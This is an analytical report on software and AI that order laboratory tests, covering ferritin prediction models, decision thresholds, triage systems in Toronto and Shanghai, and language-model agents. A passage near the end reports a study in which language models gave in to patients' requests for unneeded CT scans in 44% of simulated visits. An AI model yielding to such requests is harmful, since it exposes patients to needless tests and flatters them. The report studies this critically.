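A model trained on doctors' past orders reproduces their habits, including their omissions. It can still catch an omission when one doctor forgets a test that colleagues usually order for similar patients. This would explain why the chart review in Boston found genuine slips. But if nearly all the doctors in a hospital neglect a test, the model will tend to omit it too. In British Columbia, for example, most patients starting antipsychotic drugs had none of the recommended baseline tests. A model trained on those records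 would predict a low probability of testing for most such patients, and a laboratory that relied on it would leave them untested.

A model trained on doctors' past orders can repeat their bad habits and still get an excellent score, so the problem is easy to miss. Islam, Poly and colleagues (2021), in *Deep into Laboratory*, trained a model on 1.46 million Taiwanese prescriptions to recommend any of 315 tests from the patient's age, sex, diagnoses and drugs. They report an AUC of 0.98 and argue that the model can reduce both over- and underuse. But they measured its success by agreement with what physicians had ordered, so a model that reproduced every order, including the wasteful ones, would have scored perfectly. The score is good evidence that doctors' orders are predictable, but it doesn't show that the recommendations are appropriate. They also used only visits with at least one test,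 so the model had no examples of patients who needed none.

McDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using hand-written rules to remove clear mistakes from the training data. That would help where people can agree on what a mistake is. For ferritin, the reason for using a model was that such rules were hard to write.

Training on results avoids copying doctors' habits directly. *Rise of the Machines*, a 2021 review, describes an earlier model by Luo and colleagues that predicted ferritin results with an AUC of 0.97. But a model can learn only from patients whose doctors ordered ferritin, and doctors have reasons for choosing them. For example, two women of the same age might have identical blood counts, but only one has a ferritin test, because she told her doctor about heavy periods. The other has no symptoms. A model that uses only the blood count learns from the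 first woman and then gives the second the same probability of iron deficiency, which is probably too high.

In a supplementary analysis of the Boston data, McDermott and colleagues found that, among patients who had a ferritin test, low results became steadily more common as the predicted probability of an order rose. Doctors were therefore selecting patients who were more likely to be deficient, so the untested majority must differ from the patients who were tested.

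In Verona, 44.2% of the patients had low ferritin, far more than one would expect among everyone who has a blood count. If the true figure in that wider group were 10%, and the model kept the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 35% of the patients it flagged would have low ferritin, instead of 79%. Negrini and colleagues recognise that their patients are a selected group and want further validation before anyone considers the model for reflex testing. The best remedy would be to measure ferritin in leftover blood from a random sample of patients, whatever their doctors had ordered, and train or at least test the model on those results. This would raise its own consent problem, because it would produce results that nobody had requested.

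A test that is likely to come back abnormal may not be useful. A patient already taking iron for a known deficiency may be very likely to have low ferritin, but another test might not change the treatment. Kim and colleagues point out that testing is most useful when the outcome is uncertain, and may be unnecessary when the probability of a positive result is very low or very high. *LabTOP* (2025) takes this idea further with a model that predicts the numerical results of laboratory tests. It proposes that hospitals use confident predictions directly and test only when the model is uncertain. This seems risky in intensive care, one of the proposed settings, because doctors there repeat tests partly to catch changes that earlier results would not have predicted.

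### Choosing the decision threshold

The probability required before the laboratory adds a test depends on how bad an unneeded test is compared with how good a needed one is.

Let *p* be the probability that a patient needs the test. Let *B* be the net benefit of doing a needed test, such as earlier treatment, after subtracting the cost of the test. Let *C* be the net cost of doing an unneeded one, including the reagents, the doctor's time, and any worry or further investigation that follows. Compared with doing nothing, the expected gain from adding the test is

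*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*.

The test is worth adding when this is greater than zero, or when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*. Moving the terms that contain *p* to one side gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*).

If *C* is 1 and *B* is 9, the threshold is 1/10, or 0.10. At that probability, ten added tests would on average include one needed test, which gains 9, and nine unneeded ones, which lose 9 in total. The table shows what happens to three patients under different views of the benefit, with *C* fixed at 1.

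| Benefit of a needed test | Threshold | Patient with *p* = 0.07 | Patient with *p* = 0.15 | Patient with *p* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.05 | Test | Test | Test |
| 9 | 0.10 | No test | Test | Test |
| 4 | 0.20 | No test | No test | Test |
| 1 | 0.50 | No test | No test | No test |

The model and the patients are the same in every row, and only the assumed harm of missing an iron deficiency changes. A doctor deciding whether to test a patient's ferritin judges that harm each time, usually without numbers, and can adjust the judgement to the patient. In a man of 70, iron deficiency may be the first sign of bowel cancer, while in a woman of 25 it more often has a less serious cause, so the benefit of finding it may differ a lot. A laboratory that sets one threshold for everyone makes a single clinical judgement for both of these patients and for every later one.

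Choosing a threshold on statistical grounds still involves this judgement. Islam and colleagues recommend a cut-off between 0.30 and 0.35, where their model struck a reasonable balance between missed and excess recommendations. If one treats the model's output as the probability that a test is needed, this range implies that a needed test does about twice as much good as an unneeded one does harm. Negrini and colleagues used 0.5, a common default, for one of their models. That would imply that a needless ferritin test is as bad as a missed deficiency, and few doctors would agree. Neither paper argues for these ratios, and the researchers may not have considered them.

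Fixed rules involve the same kind of judgement. Murphy (2021) notes in *Reflex and reflective testing* that laboratory professionals set the algorithms for reflex tests. iLFT uses a stricter upper limit for ALT, which leads to more needless tests but less missed disease. A GP knows what an ALT of 40 looks like in practice and can argue about that limit, but would find it much harder to judge whether 0.10 is the right probability cut-off for ferritin. Even researchers can get confused, as when Islam and colleagues suggest that a physician could raise the cut-off to get more recommendations, though raising it produces fewer.

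The formula also works only if *p* is the probability that the patient needs the test. The Boston model instead gives the probability that a doctor would order ferritin, which was 12.2% for the average blood count. With a threshold of 10%, the laboratory would add ferritin even for a patient with an average predicted probability.

### What doctors can no longer inspect

A GP who wonders why iLFT added a hepatitis test can find the rule that triggered it. If a random forest had added the test, the explanation would be a calculation over hundreds of decision trees. The laboratory could print all the trees, but nobody could use the printout to judge whether the test was sensible for a particular patient.

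Researchers therefore often publish a ranking of the inputs by their importance to the model. In Boston, one of the most informative inputs was whether the patient had had a ferritin test in the previous two years. McDermott and colleagues think this mostly reflects a history of iron problems, but that it may also reflect whether the patient's doctor tends to order ferritin. The ranking is useful because it shows that the model may rely on doctors' habits, but it can't separate the two explanations. It also applies to the model as a whole, so it doesn't explain why a particular patient was tested. The Verona ranking is even less helpful because Negrini and colleagues took it from a random forest, from which the data were easier to extract, although a different kind of model had performed best.

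A method called SHAP explains individual predictions. It takes the difference between one patient's prediction and the average, and divides it among the inputs according to how much each changes the result when combined with the others. Suppose the average probability of a ferritin order is 0.12 and the model gives a patient 0.31. SHAP might attribute 0.10 of the difference to an earlier ferritin test, 0.06 to small red cells and 0.03 to an unusual variation in their size. A doctor who knows the earlier test was a mistake would have good reason to disregard the prediction.

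SHAP shows which inputs raised or lowered a model's prediction. The prediction can still be wrong when those inputs are medically sensible, and SHAP doesn't show whether the training target was wrong or an important fact was missing. *MLPTR-CC* (2026), a paper on a model that recommends several tests at once from a patient's symptoms, therefore goes too far in claiming that SHAP helps clinicians "understand and validate the model's reasoning". In the Stanford study, SHAP showed that the model relied on age, earlier diagnoses and the blood count, as a haematologist would. But a clinician who reviewed cases where the model and the doctors strongly disagreed found that some disagreements arose because the results of earlier mutation tests were in outside records or written notes that the model could not access. SHAP could not have revealed this because it explains a prediction only through the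 inputs the model has.

Language models can give reasons in ordinary prose. These reasons are easier to read but even less reliable as explanations. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad warn against assuming that such text describes how the model produced its answer.

One alternative is to use a model to find a pattern and then write it down as a rule. Okonkwo suggests that machine learning could check decision trees drawn up by a team of specialists, or propose new ones where no guideline exists. Based on the Verona results, this might reduce accuracy only slightly. A single decision tree, which can be drawn as a flowchart, had an AUC of 0.811, against 0.858 for the best model. Both identified about 75% of the patients with low ferritin, but the tree wrongly flagged 21% of those with normal ferritin, compared with 16% for the best model. Some laboratories might well accept the extra tests in return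 for a rule that doctors can read and challenge.

*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (2026) proposes another way to combine the two approaches in tissue pathology. Specialists would maintain the reflex rules as flowcharts that both people and software can read. One rule calls for a particular protein stain on every new bowel cancer. A language model would compare the pathologist's draft diagnosis with the rules and start the matching procedure. The pathologist could inspect the rule but not how the model interprets the diagnosis.

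### When the laboratory or its patients change

A model's performance can decline after the laboratory installs it, even if nobody alters the software. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad list new analysers, new batches of reagents and changes in calibration among the causes. If a new analyser reported red cells as slightly larger than the old one did, some patients with iron deficiency would have results closer to normal, and the model would stop adding ferritin for them. A fixed rule based on cell size would make the same mistake, but staff could see which number to change. A random forest may use cell size in hundreds of trees alongside other inputs, so the laboratory would have to convert the new measurements to the old scale or retrain the model.

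It is uncertain how much such changes matter in practice. Yesil and colleagues, whose study the same review describes, added 26 combinations of realistic measurement errors to the data for a sepsis prediction model. The model's performance changed by varying amounts, but the differences in AUC were not statistically significant. This is only partly reassuring, because AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, not whether its probabilities are right. If a calibration change raised every patient's probability by half, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same. But a patient whose probability rose from 0.08 to 0.12 would cross a threshold of 0.10, and the laboratory would add the test.

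During the Stanford model's trial, an EHR update changed drug names and the laboratory added genes to the panel. The AUC was 0.77 in live use and 0.76 on past records, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that the model is robust. The live trial was too small to confirm this, since the 95% confidence interval for its AUC ran from 0.66 to 0.87.

The patients may also change, for instance when a hospital opens a cancer clinic or a laboratory takes on work from another region. The same problem arises when a model moves to another hospital, which is a reason to check it on local patients first. Hospitals can even define an abnormal result differently. The Verona researchers counted ferritin as low below 30 micrograms per litre in women and 50 in men. The Boston laboratory's limits were 10 and 30, presumably in equivalent units, although the paper prints milligrams per decilitre. A ferritin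 of 20 in a woman would therefore be labelled low in the Verona training data but reported as normal in Boston.

Finally, a model in use changes the records from which its successor will learn. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a working system whose developers retrained the model on people's classifications that the model itself had influenced, which affected how well the updated version appeared to perform. The same could happen with ferritin. Each test the model added would enter the records as a ferritin test after a blood count, which is the outcome the Boston model learned to predict. Doctors might also stop ordering ferritin themselves, expecting the laboratory to add it. Patients the model overlooked would then go untested, and the next version would be trained on them as patients who had not needed the test. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to record which tests the model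 had added and evaluate new versions on cases that people had reviewed independently.

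## Can software order tests before a clinician has decided anything?

The models described so far worked from a clinician's request, such as an order for a blood count or a gene panel. In an emergency department, patients may wait for hours before a doctor requests anything, and then wait again for the results. Many adult departments shorten the second wait with nursing medical directives. These standing approvals let the triage nurse, who assesses how urgent each new case is, order certain tests under a written protocol, but the nurse applies them only after seeing the patient.

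In *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Medical Directives to Expedite Care*, Singh, Nagaraj and colleagues (2022) asked whether trained models could place such orders automatically. They used records of 77,219 emergency department visits at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) between July 2018 and June 2019.

### Automatic orders at triage in Toronto

Directives are less common in children's hospitals, partly because of concerns about overtesting and partly because some tests are harder to do in children. An adult can usually give a urine sample on request, but a small child may need a lot of persuasion or a catheter. That difficulty is also a reason to start testing early. Singh and colleagues add that nurses apply directives inconsistently and can manage only a limited number of them.

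The study covered six tests. The two laboratory tests were the urine dipstick, a strip that changes colour when urine contains signs of infection or other abnormalities, and a test for bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice. The others were an electrocardiogram (ECG), forearm X-rays, and ultrasound scans of the abdomen and of the testicles. The models received the information available at the end of triage, including the child's age, weight, vital signs and symptoms, the time of arrival, the distance from home, and medical terms extracted from the triage notes. They therefore relied heavily on what a nurse had noticed and written down, although no doctor had seen the child.

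Unlike the Boston and Verona models, these models predicted a diagnosis. Each estimated whether the child would leave with one of a set of diagnoses, and a fixed list linked that set to a test. For example, a predicted wrist fracture would trigger a forearm X-ray. Singh and colleagues chose this target so that the models would not learn doctors' ordering habits. This only partly works, because many diagnoses depend on a test. If a doctor never tested a child's urine, the record is unlikely to show a urinary infection, and the model is trained as if the child didn't have one.

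Doctors' habits also influenced the models' scores, because the researchers counted a prediction as correct if the child had a linked diagnosis or if a doctor had ordered the test. They included doctors' orders because a negative result can be useful, as when an X-ray rules out a fracture after a hard fall. But, as with the Taiwanese model, matching a doctor's needless order then counts as a success. Singh and colleagues estimate that only 11% of the dipsticks doctors ordered led to a linked diagnosis, so a high score for this test mostly shows that the model picked children whom doctors also tested.

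### What the 22.3% counts

Singh and colleagues set high decision thresholds, so that the software would order few unneeded tests at the price of leaving many children to wait for a doctor. For the dipstick, the best model had a PPV of 0.91 and a true-positive rate of 0.30, meaning that it found 30% of the children who counted as needing the test. There were 9,631 of them in the year, so the number of correct automatic orders would be

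0.30 × 9,631 ≈ 2,889.

These make up 91% of all the automatic orders, so the total is 2,889 / 0.91 ≈ 3,175. The remaining 286 dipsticks would go to children who had neither the test nor a linked diagnosis. The study's measure of excess testing adds these to the tests that counted as needed and divides by the latter:

(9,631 + 286) / 9,631 ≈ 1.03.

Dipstick testing would therefore rise by 3%. This figure is low partly because the calculation includes 6,742 children for whom the software would do nothing. Of the dipsticks the software ordered, 9% would be extra. The table shows the same calculation for all six tests, using the best model for each.

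| Test | Children who had the test or a linked diagnosis | Correct automatic orders | Extra tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urine dipstick | 9,631 | 2,889 | 286 |
| Abdominal ultrasound | 2,709 | 271 | 44 |
| ECG | 2,032 | 1,219 | 232 |
| Bilirubin | 1,344 | 1,210 | 77 |
| Forearm X-ray | 1,038 | 104 | 31 |
| Testicular ultrasound | 460 | 184 | 25 |
| Total | 17,214 | 5,877 | 695 |

The bilirubin model finds 90% of the children with few extra tests, probably because jaundice is easy to see and the nurse writes it down. The models for abdominal ultrasound and forearm X-rays find only 10%.

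At the thresholds Singh and colleagues chose, the models would find 5,877 of the 17,214 children who received at least one of the six tests, or 7.6% of all visits. With the extra tests included, the software would place an order in about 8.5% of visits. Both shares are probably a little too high, because a child who had two of the tests counts twice. Singh and colleagues say the models may help streamline care for 22.3% of all visits, but this can't be right. Their methods section gives 22.3% as the share of patients who received at least one of the tests (17,214 of 77,219), and the models would have to find every one of those children to help that many. The hospital has repeated the larger figure in SickKids' *Reimagining the future of paediatric care through AI*, which anticipates faster care for "over 22 per cent" of emergency patients.

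According to the same page, the models should save patients an average of two to three hours in the department, which also seems too optimistic. Singh and colleagues measured the time between the end of triage and the doctor's order, which averaged 165 minutes across the six tests and 183 for the dipstick. The software would place the order that much earlier, but the doctor would not arrive any sooner. Suppose a doctor sees a child three hours after triage, orders a dipstick, and comes back with the result 40 minutes later. With an automatic order, the result would be ready at the first meeting, so the visit would be 40 minutes shorter. Singh and colleagues say they still need a prospective study of time and cost.

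### The case for leaving the clinician out

One clear safety advantage of the design is that a child the software misses still waits for a doctor as before, and so is no worse off than under current practice. But this doesn't protect children who get an unneeded test. In the dipstick model, such errors were more common in girls aged two to ten than in boys of the same age, and an unneeded dipstick can be unpleasant for a child who can't give a sample on request.

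Singh and colleagues also argue that automatic orders avoid alert fatigue, the tendency of clinicians who see too many computer warnings to stop reading them. Automatic orders do this by removing the alert, but the alert was also the doctors' chance to refuse the test. Doctors who ignore alerts wouldn't necessarily agree with the orders. The software could instead show a drafted order to the triage nurse, who is with the child at that moment and could accept or reject it in seconds. The study did not compare the two designs. With 3,175 dipsticks a year, the nurses would see fewer than nine drafts a day, which seems too few to cause fatigue, though a system that covered many more tests might.

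The researchers would use the SHAP method described above to explain each order to staff and families. The most influential inputs in their charts are mostly sensible. For example, a mention of appendicitis raises the chance of an abdominal scan. But the charts also include the visit's serial number, which rises with the date of arrival and may reflect the season or some change in the hospital during the year. A parent who asked why the software had ordered a test would learn little from that number.

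All of these results come from past records. The next step was a silent trial like the one at Stanford, in which clinicians don't see the models' output. *SickKids gets ready to deploy their new AI apps developed in-house* (Canadian Healthcare Technology, March 2025) reported that most of the emergency triage models were in silent trials awaiting final approval. The hospital's technical director for AI expected them to be in clinical use by early 2026. SickKids' undated page with the 22% figure describes the test-ordering models as in a silent trial, and its *Providing Faster Care in Emergency Medicine with AI* says only that a team "is working to implement" them. None of these accounts reports an automatic order for a real patient. One triage model was already in use in March 2025, but it alerts the psychiatric team to a child in crisis and orders no tests. Singh also runs a company called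 Hero AI, which may give him a commercial interest in the outcome.

### Tests before the consultation in Shanghai

In 2018 Shanghai Children's Medical Center went further in practice by introducing XIAO YI, a system it developed with the company YITU so that children could have tests before they saw a doctor. *Artificial intelligence-assisted reduction in patients' waiting time for outpatient process* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. Most patients at large Chinese hospitals come without an appointment. They queue to see a doctor, who often sends them for a test, and then queue again with the result.

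To use XIAO YI, a parent registers the child and opens a program in the messaging app WeChat. The software asks about the child's main complaint and bases each further question on the last answer. When it has enough information, it predicts a diagnosis and selects matching tests, much like the Toronto models. For a 12-year-old with blood in the urine and back pain, it might predict kidney stones and select a blood count, a urine test and an ultrasound scan. The developers restricted it to cheap tests that are not very invasive, so the doctor would decide on a CT scan. The parent then pays, and the child has the tests. Parents who disagree with the selection can join the ordinary queue.

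XIAO YI drafts test orders, and a clinician decides on each test. "Backstage doctors" in each department review every item, change the selection where necessary, and must approve it before the parent can pay. The paper describes this review in one passage but leaves it out of its later step-by-step account of a visit, and its summary says that the system helps outpatients "automatically order" tests. The doctor who approves the tests need not be the one who later examines the child, and relies on a parent's answers to a chatbot. The backstage doctors sometimes had to deal with parents who wanted to add unrelated tests. Li and colleagues don't report how long the doctors spent on an order or how often they changed one, so it is hard to tell whether the review was a real check or a formality.

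The first evaluation compared 6,171 visits that used the software with 6,171 that did not, matched by time of registration. The median time from registration to the first test was 0.38 hours with XIAO YI and 1.97 hours without it. (The paper once describes 0.38 hours as less than five minutes, but it is about 23.) The total cost was also slightly lower with the software, at 336 yuan compared with 365. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the software does not make care more expensive. But they excluded every child who had no laboratory test, so the group without the software was missing the children whom doctors sent home untested. The comparison therefore could not show whether some of the XIAO YI children had tests that doctors would not have ordered. Parents had also chosen whether to use the software.

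### The Shanghai trial

A randomised trial of the same system, now called Smart-doctor, avoids the second problem. *Using artificial intelligence to reduce queuing time and improve satisfaction* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2022) reports on 626 children who came to the internal medicine department with a cough, diarrhoea, vomiting or pain on urinating. Half of them used the software before seeing a doctor.

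| Outcome | With the software | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from registration to entering the doctor's office | 8.8 minutes | 46.1 minutes |
| Median time with the doctor | 0.35 minutes | 2.68 minutes |
| Median length of the whole visit | 40.2 minutes | 110.4 minutes |
| Average test fees | 117 yuan | 143 yuan |
| Average drug fees | 27 yuan | 126 yuan |

Visits were clearly much shorter, but some details are puzzling. The paper's summary gives the usual queuing time as 21.8 minutes, less than half the figure in its results table. The groups also differed more than one would expect after randomisation. In the software group, 85% of the children came on a weekday, compared with 67% in the usual-care group. Children in the usual-care group missed their turn in the queue three times as often, and missing a turn added about 45 minutes. After adjusting for this and other factors,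 the researchers still found a difference of about 29 minutes in queuing time. The fall in drug fees is the strangest result, because an earlier blood test should not cut spending on drugs by almost 80%. In the earlier study, families who used the software had spent slightly more on drugs than the others.

The trial gives only indirect evidence on whether the tests were appropriate. Li and colleagues argue that lower fees show the children did not get more tests. But the software could order only cheap tests, so the same bill might cover more of them. The share of children who needed a second round of tests was similar in both groups (3.8% with the software and 6.1% without). This suggests that the software missed few of the tests doctors would have ordered at the start, at least for common complaints. The researchers had excluded 45 children with more complicated symptoms.

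They had also checked the software against guidelines, using the records of almost 10,000 earlier patients. Two specialists reviewed each case, and a third helped to settle disagreements. The software's selection was entirely correct for 92% of patients with respiratory disease and 85% of those with stomach or bowel disease. In the remaining cases, it had missed or added at least one test. An earlier check had found that 85% of its errors were missing tests. The developers intended it to err this way because the doctor could order those tests later.

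Consultations in the software group lasted a median of 21 seconds. Much of the doctor's usual work, such as taking the history and choosing the tests, had already been done, and the figure excludes the backstage doctor's time. Even so, the doctor was seeing the child for the first time, with the results already on the screen, and had little time to ask why the child had the tests.

By the time of the first paper, XIAO YI had assisted more than 270,000 visits, and other hospitals in the same part of Shanghai had begun to use it. This makes it the best evidence that software can select tests before the consultation on a large scale. It is less helpful as a comparison for SickKids, because the Shanghai hospital still required a doctor's approval. A registered trial in Chinese specialty clinics, *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*, should show more about what doctors do with drafts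 prepared by software. Patients answer the software's questions before the visit, and the researchers will record whether the physician uses, edits or discards the resulting draft, and how many tests follow.

### Language-model agents

XIAO YI uses language processing to interpret medical text, but its developers fixed in advance which tests it could choose. Newer systems use general language models, which can suggest almost any test from a plain-language description. A model connected to other software, so that it can search a catalogue or fill in an order, is called an agent. Most of what companies have said about agents in laboratories concerns plans or their own unpublished evaluations.

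In October 2026 Clinisys, whose software is used by more than 7,000 laboratories, announced a plan for AI in its products. *Clinisys Unveils AI Innovation Roadmap* (Pennic, 2026) describes a progression from systems that store records to agents that carry out laboratory work "under human approval". The company also plans tools that let laboratory staff set up automated steps, including reflex testing, without writing code. The announcement gives no results, and "human approval" is vague. It could mean that a doctor approves each test for each patient, in which case the agent would draft orders. It could also mean that a laboratory manager approves a workflow once and the agent then applies it to everyone, placing orders automatically under a standing approval that the ordering clinicians might never have seen.

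Epic, a major supplier of EHR software, appears to be testing a more modest system that only suggests orders. The Detroit pathologist Gaurav Sharma, who had heard about the pilot at a meeting, described it in a roundtable published in August by the pathology magazine CAP TODAY (2026). When a clinician opens a patient's record, the software searches laboratory results, scans and diagnoses for patterns the clinician may have missed, and offers advice. Sharma liked the idea because he thinks missing tests may be a bigger problem than unneeded ones. He suggested that such software could also alert a pathologist and a cancer specialist when each had assumed that the other would order a standard gene test. But he said that automatic ordering of laboratory tests "is what we want to avoid". His account is second-hand and includes no results.

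Lab4U, a Russian laboratory company, lets patients decide which tests to order. According to CNews' *ИИ-агенты научились собирать пациентам готовую корзину лабораторных анализов*, which relies on a company statement, customers can connect their own AI assistant to the laboratory's catalogue of 780 tests and test packages. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets language models work with outside software. Clinisys also plans to use it. A customer can photograph a doctor's list of tests or write that they want to check their thyroid. The assistant chooses the tests, checks that they are available in the customer's city, and produces a link to a filled shopping basket. The customer then enters personal details on the laboratory's website and places the order.

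This is a drafted order, but the patient completes it. If the patient starts from a doctor's list, the assistant mainly has to copy it correctly, but a request such as "check my thyroid" may involve no ordering clinician at all. The assistant doesn't receive the patient's earlier results from Lab4U, so it can't account for a normal result on the same test last month unless the patient mentions it.

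Lab4U reports that in its own test of 132 scenarios based on real customer requests, the assistant produced a basket in 92% and the contents matched a reference answer in 90%. The company does not say in its statement who wrote the reference answers, and it combines the results for doctors' lists and open requests. If half the scenarios were lists and the assistant copied all of them correctly, it could have been wrong in a fifth of the cases where it had to choose the tests itself. The company acknowledges that the results also depend on which language model the customer uses.

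### When software reads the order form

Software can also misread a request and so order a test that no clinician chose. Many laboratories still receive orders on paper or by fax, and staff type them into the LIS. LigoLab, an American LIS company, sells software that reads these forms. In a CAP TODAY (2025) discussion published in December, its chief executive, Suren Avunjian, said that each output "still goes through human verification". In August 2026, however, the company announced a partnership with MarginLogic Health AI. According to LigoLab (2026), orders that the new software reads with high confidence can go directly into the laboratory's workflow, and staff see only those with incomplete or uncertain information.

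The software doesn't judge whether a test is useful, but its reading errors can still reduce clinicians' control. If it reads a tick beside "free T3" as one beside "free T4", the laboratory runs a test that the doctor did not request, under the doctor's name. The confidence score is a decision threshold like the one for ferritin, but it concerns whether the software has read the form correctly. It does not catch forms that the software misreads with high confidence.

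LigoLab's announcement contains no error rates. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory receives 1,000 paper forms a day, and that the software passes 800 of them without review and reads 99.5% of those correctly. Four patients a day would have a wrong order that nobody had checked against the form. Staff who type in forms by hand also make mistakes, possibly more, so the software may still be an improvement. A laboratory could find out by having staff check a random sample of the high-confidence forms.

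Having a person check everything also has problems. In the 2025 discussion, Epic's vice president for laboratories, Nick Trentadue, said he did not want to turn everyone into "an AI reviewer" who has to look through a thousand requisitions that a language model has processed. A person who does this all day is unlikely to stay attentive. Letting the clearest cases through unchecked seems reasonable when the software is reading forms and the laboratory knows the error rate. It would be much harder to justify when the software is choosing tests, because there is no form to compare its answer with.

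### Do language models know when not to test?

None of these companies has published evidence that its agents choose appropriate tests, so the best available evidence is research on language models in general. Two studies from 2026 seem at first to reach opposite conclusions.

Dean Ariel, Guy Laban and Stav Andelman, of the Israeli health organisation Clalit, Ben-Gurion University and Rabin Medical Center, published the more favourable one in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They examined low-value care, which *Low-value medical orders* defines as services with little or no clinical benefit relative to their cost or risk. They started with 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, an international campaign against such care. For each recommendation, they wrote ten scenarios in which a patient did not need the test or treatment and five in which a similar patient did, according to UA.News' *Israeli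 study finds AI advised unnecessary ultrasounds in 42.8% of responses*. For example, a young man whose back hurts after moving furniture doesn't need a scan, but a woman with new back pain at night and a history of breast cancer may. Six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each answered all 225 scenarios three times, for a total of 4,050 answers.

The models recommended an unneeded test or treatment in 5.4% of the answers where they should have advised against it, and wrongly advised against a needed one in 0.6%. Most of the unneeded recommendations came from two topics. The Jewish Chronicle's *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* reports that the models recommended needless ECGs in 28.3% of answers about low-risk patients, and needless ultrasound scans in 42.8% of answers about small thyroid nodules found by chance. Each topic accounts for 180 of the 2,700 answers in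 which the models should have advised against a test or treatment, so together they produced about 128 of the roughly 146 errors. The error rate on the other 13 topics was below 1%.

American professional bodies disagree about scanning small thyroid nodules, so whether some of these recommendations count as errors depends on which guideline one follows. The disagreement between models is more worrying. Laban told reporters that in the same disputed cases, one model recommended unneeded tests less than 10% of the time and another did so 80% of the time. A hospital that switched models could therefore change its testing a great deal without changing any rule.

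The scenarios were also easier than real cases. In ynet's *שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק*, Ariel says the team wrote them to make it clear when the patient did not need the intervention. The Choosing Wisely recommendations probably appeared many times in the models' training data. iXBT's *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026) reports that each model answered single questions rather than holding a conversation, and that another AI system graded the answers first, with doctors checking its grading.

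In the second study, published in *NEJM AI*, 20 general-purpose language models wrote care plans from 200 clinical notes from outpatient and emergency visits. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* reports that the models' plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the physicians' plans. Tests accounted for $176 of the models' average and $71 of the physicians'. Physicians had ordered no tests in 66.5% of the cases, and the models added tests in 45% to 79% of those, depending on the model. Between 30% and 53% of all patients would therefore have had tests when their physician ordered none. The most common additions were routine blood tests, including a blood count, HbA1c, TSH and blood fats.

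The two results are compatible because the tasks were different. Ariel and colleagues asked about one specific intervention in a case where a well-known recommendation applied. A care plan is an open list, where adding one item doesn't require removing another. A model might correctly answer that a patient doesn't need a TSH test, but still include one when asked what to do next. An agent that orders tests would have to decide what to do next, so the care-plan study is probably the better guide to how it would behave.

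The comparison may overstate the waste, however, because it treats the physician's plan as the standard, and physicians also miss tests. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed guidelines and included something the physician had left out. The physicians had also met the patients, while the models had only the notes. Instructions to save money reduced the excess but didn't remove it. The researchers conclude that the clinician who has seen the patient must still decide what to order, and that otherwise a hospital could incur the full extra cost.

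Older models showed a similar tendency. *Study finds AI is not ready to run emergency rooms* (Thompson, 2024) describes a test on 1,000 past emergency visits in which ChatGPT recommended too many X-rays, antibiotics and hospital admissions. The lead researcher, Chris Williams, suspected that the models had learned from public websites, which sensibly tell readers to see a doctor when in doubt. That advice is of little use in a hospital because the patient is already seeing a doctor.

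Research on laboratory tests is still limited. Zayed, Frans and Delvaux (2025) compared GPT-4o's choice of laboratory tests with an expert consensus, but used only 15 simulated cases. The experts sorted the tests into categories, one of which was essential tests. This is a better standard than a single doctor's order, and a larger study of this kind would be valuable.

An agent that patients use directly must also be able to refuse their requests. Ariel and colleagues did not test this but plan to do so next. *SycoEval-EM (2026)*, a study of simulated emergency visits, found that language models gave in to patients' requests for an unneeded CT scan 44.0% of the time on average, compared with 27.2% for opioid painkillers. The researchers suggest that immediate and well-known dangers, such as addiction, influence the models more than the delayed effects of a scan, such as harm from radiation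 or a harmless finding that leads to more tests. If so, the models would probably agree even more readily to a blood test, which seems to have no dangers. On Lab4U's service, a patient who asks for a basic check-up may have no symptoms to discuss, and the company makes money from every test the patient buys.

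## What is gained and lost when a test is done that no clinician chose?

The best evidence that automatic testing helps patients comes from programmes that test for viral infections. These programmes follow fixed rules, most of them very simple, and many are in routine use. There is not yet comparable evidence on how patients fare when a trained model adds tests by itself.

### Finishing a diagnosis that a doctor has begun

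Diagnosing hepatitis C usually takes two tests. The first detects antibodies, which remain in the blood after the infection has gone. According to *Optimizing diagnostic algorithms to advance Hepatitis C elimination in Italy*, only 40% to 70% of people with antibodies have an active infection. The second test detects the virus's genetic material, RNA, and shows who still needs treatment. *What Is Needed to Move Toward Single-Step Diagnosis of Current HCV Infection?* reports that 20% to 50% of patients never have the RNA test in regions without reflex testing, where a doctor has to order it separately. When Quest Diagnostics, a large American laboratory company, began adding the RNA test automatically, the share of antibody-positive patients who had it within 30 days rose from 40% to 95%.

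Advice works less well than automatic testing, though the rate at which doctors follow it can make the difference look larger than it is. One central laboratory added a written recommendation to test for hepatitis C RNA to 2,716 reports on antibody-positive patients in primary care. *Significant Improvement in Diagnosis of Hepatitis C Virus Infection* reports that doctors followed it in 52% of cases. In another 36%, the patient was already known to be infected, so doctors omitted the test for no known reason in 12%. After the laboratory made the RNA test automatic, the share of antibody-positive patients without one fell to 11% or less in every setting. The largest fall was in drug treatment centres, where 82% had previously had no RNA test.

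*Hepatitis C Virus Reflex Testing Protocol in an Emergency Department* describes a system that combined suggested and automatic orders. An on-screen alert suggested the antibody test, and clinicians accepted the suggestion for 62% of eligible patients. After the hospital introduced reflex testing, a positive result triggered the RNA test without another order. The share of antibody-positive patients who had an RNA test rose from 55% in the five months before the change to 84% in the five months after. Clinicians still decided whether to test for hepatitis C, and the automatic order made a complete diagnosis more likely. Reflex RNA testing is now common in some countries. In Spain, the share of hospitals that do it rose from 31% to 89% between 2017 and 2019, according to *Integrated Diagnosis of Hepatitis B, C, and D Viruses and HIV*.

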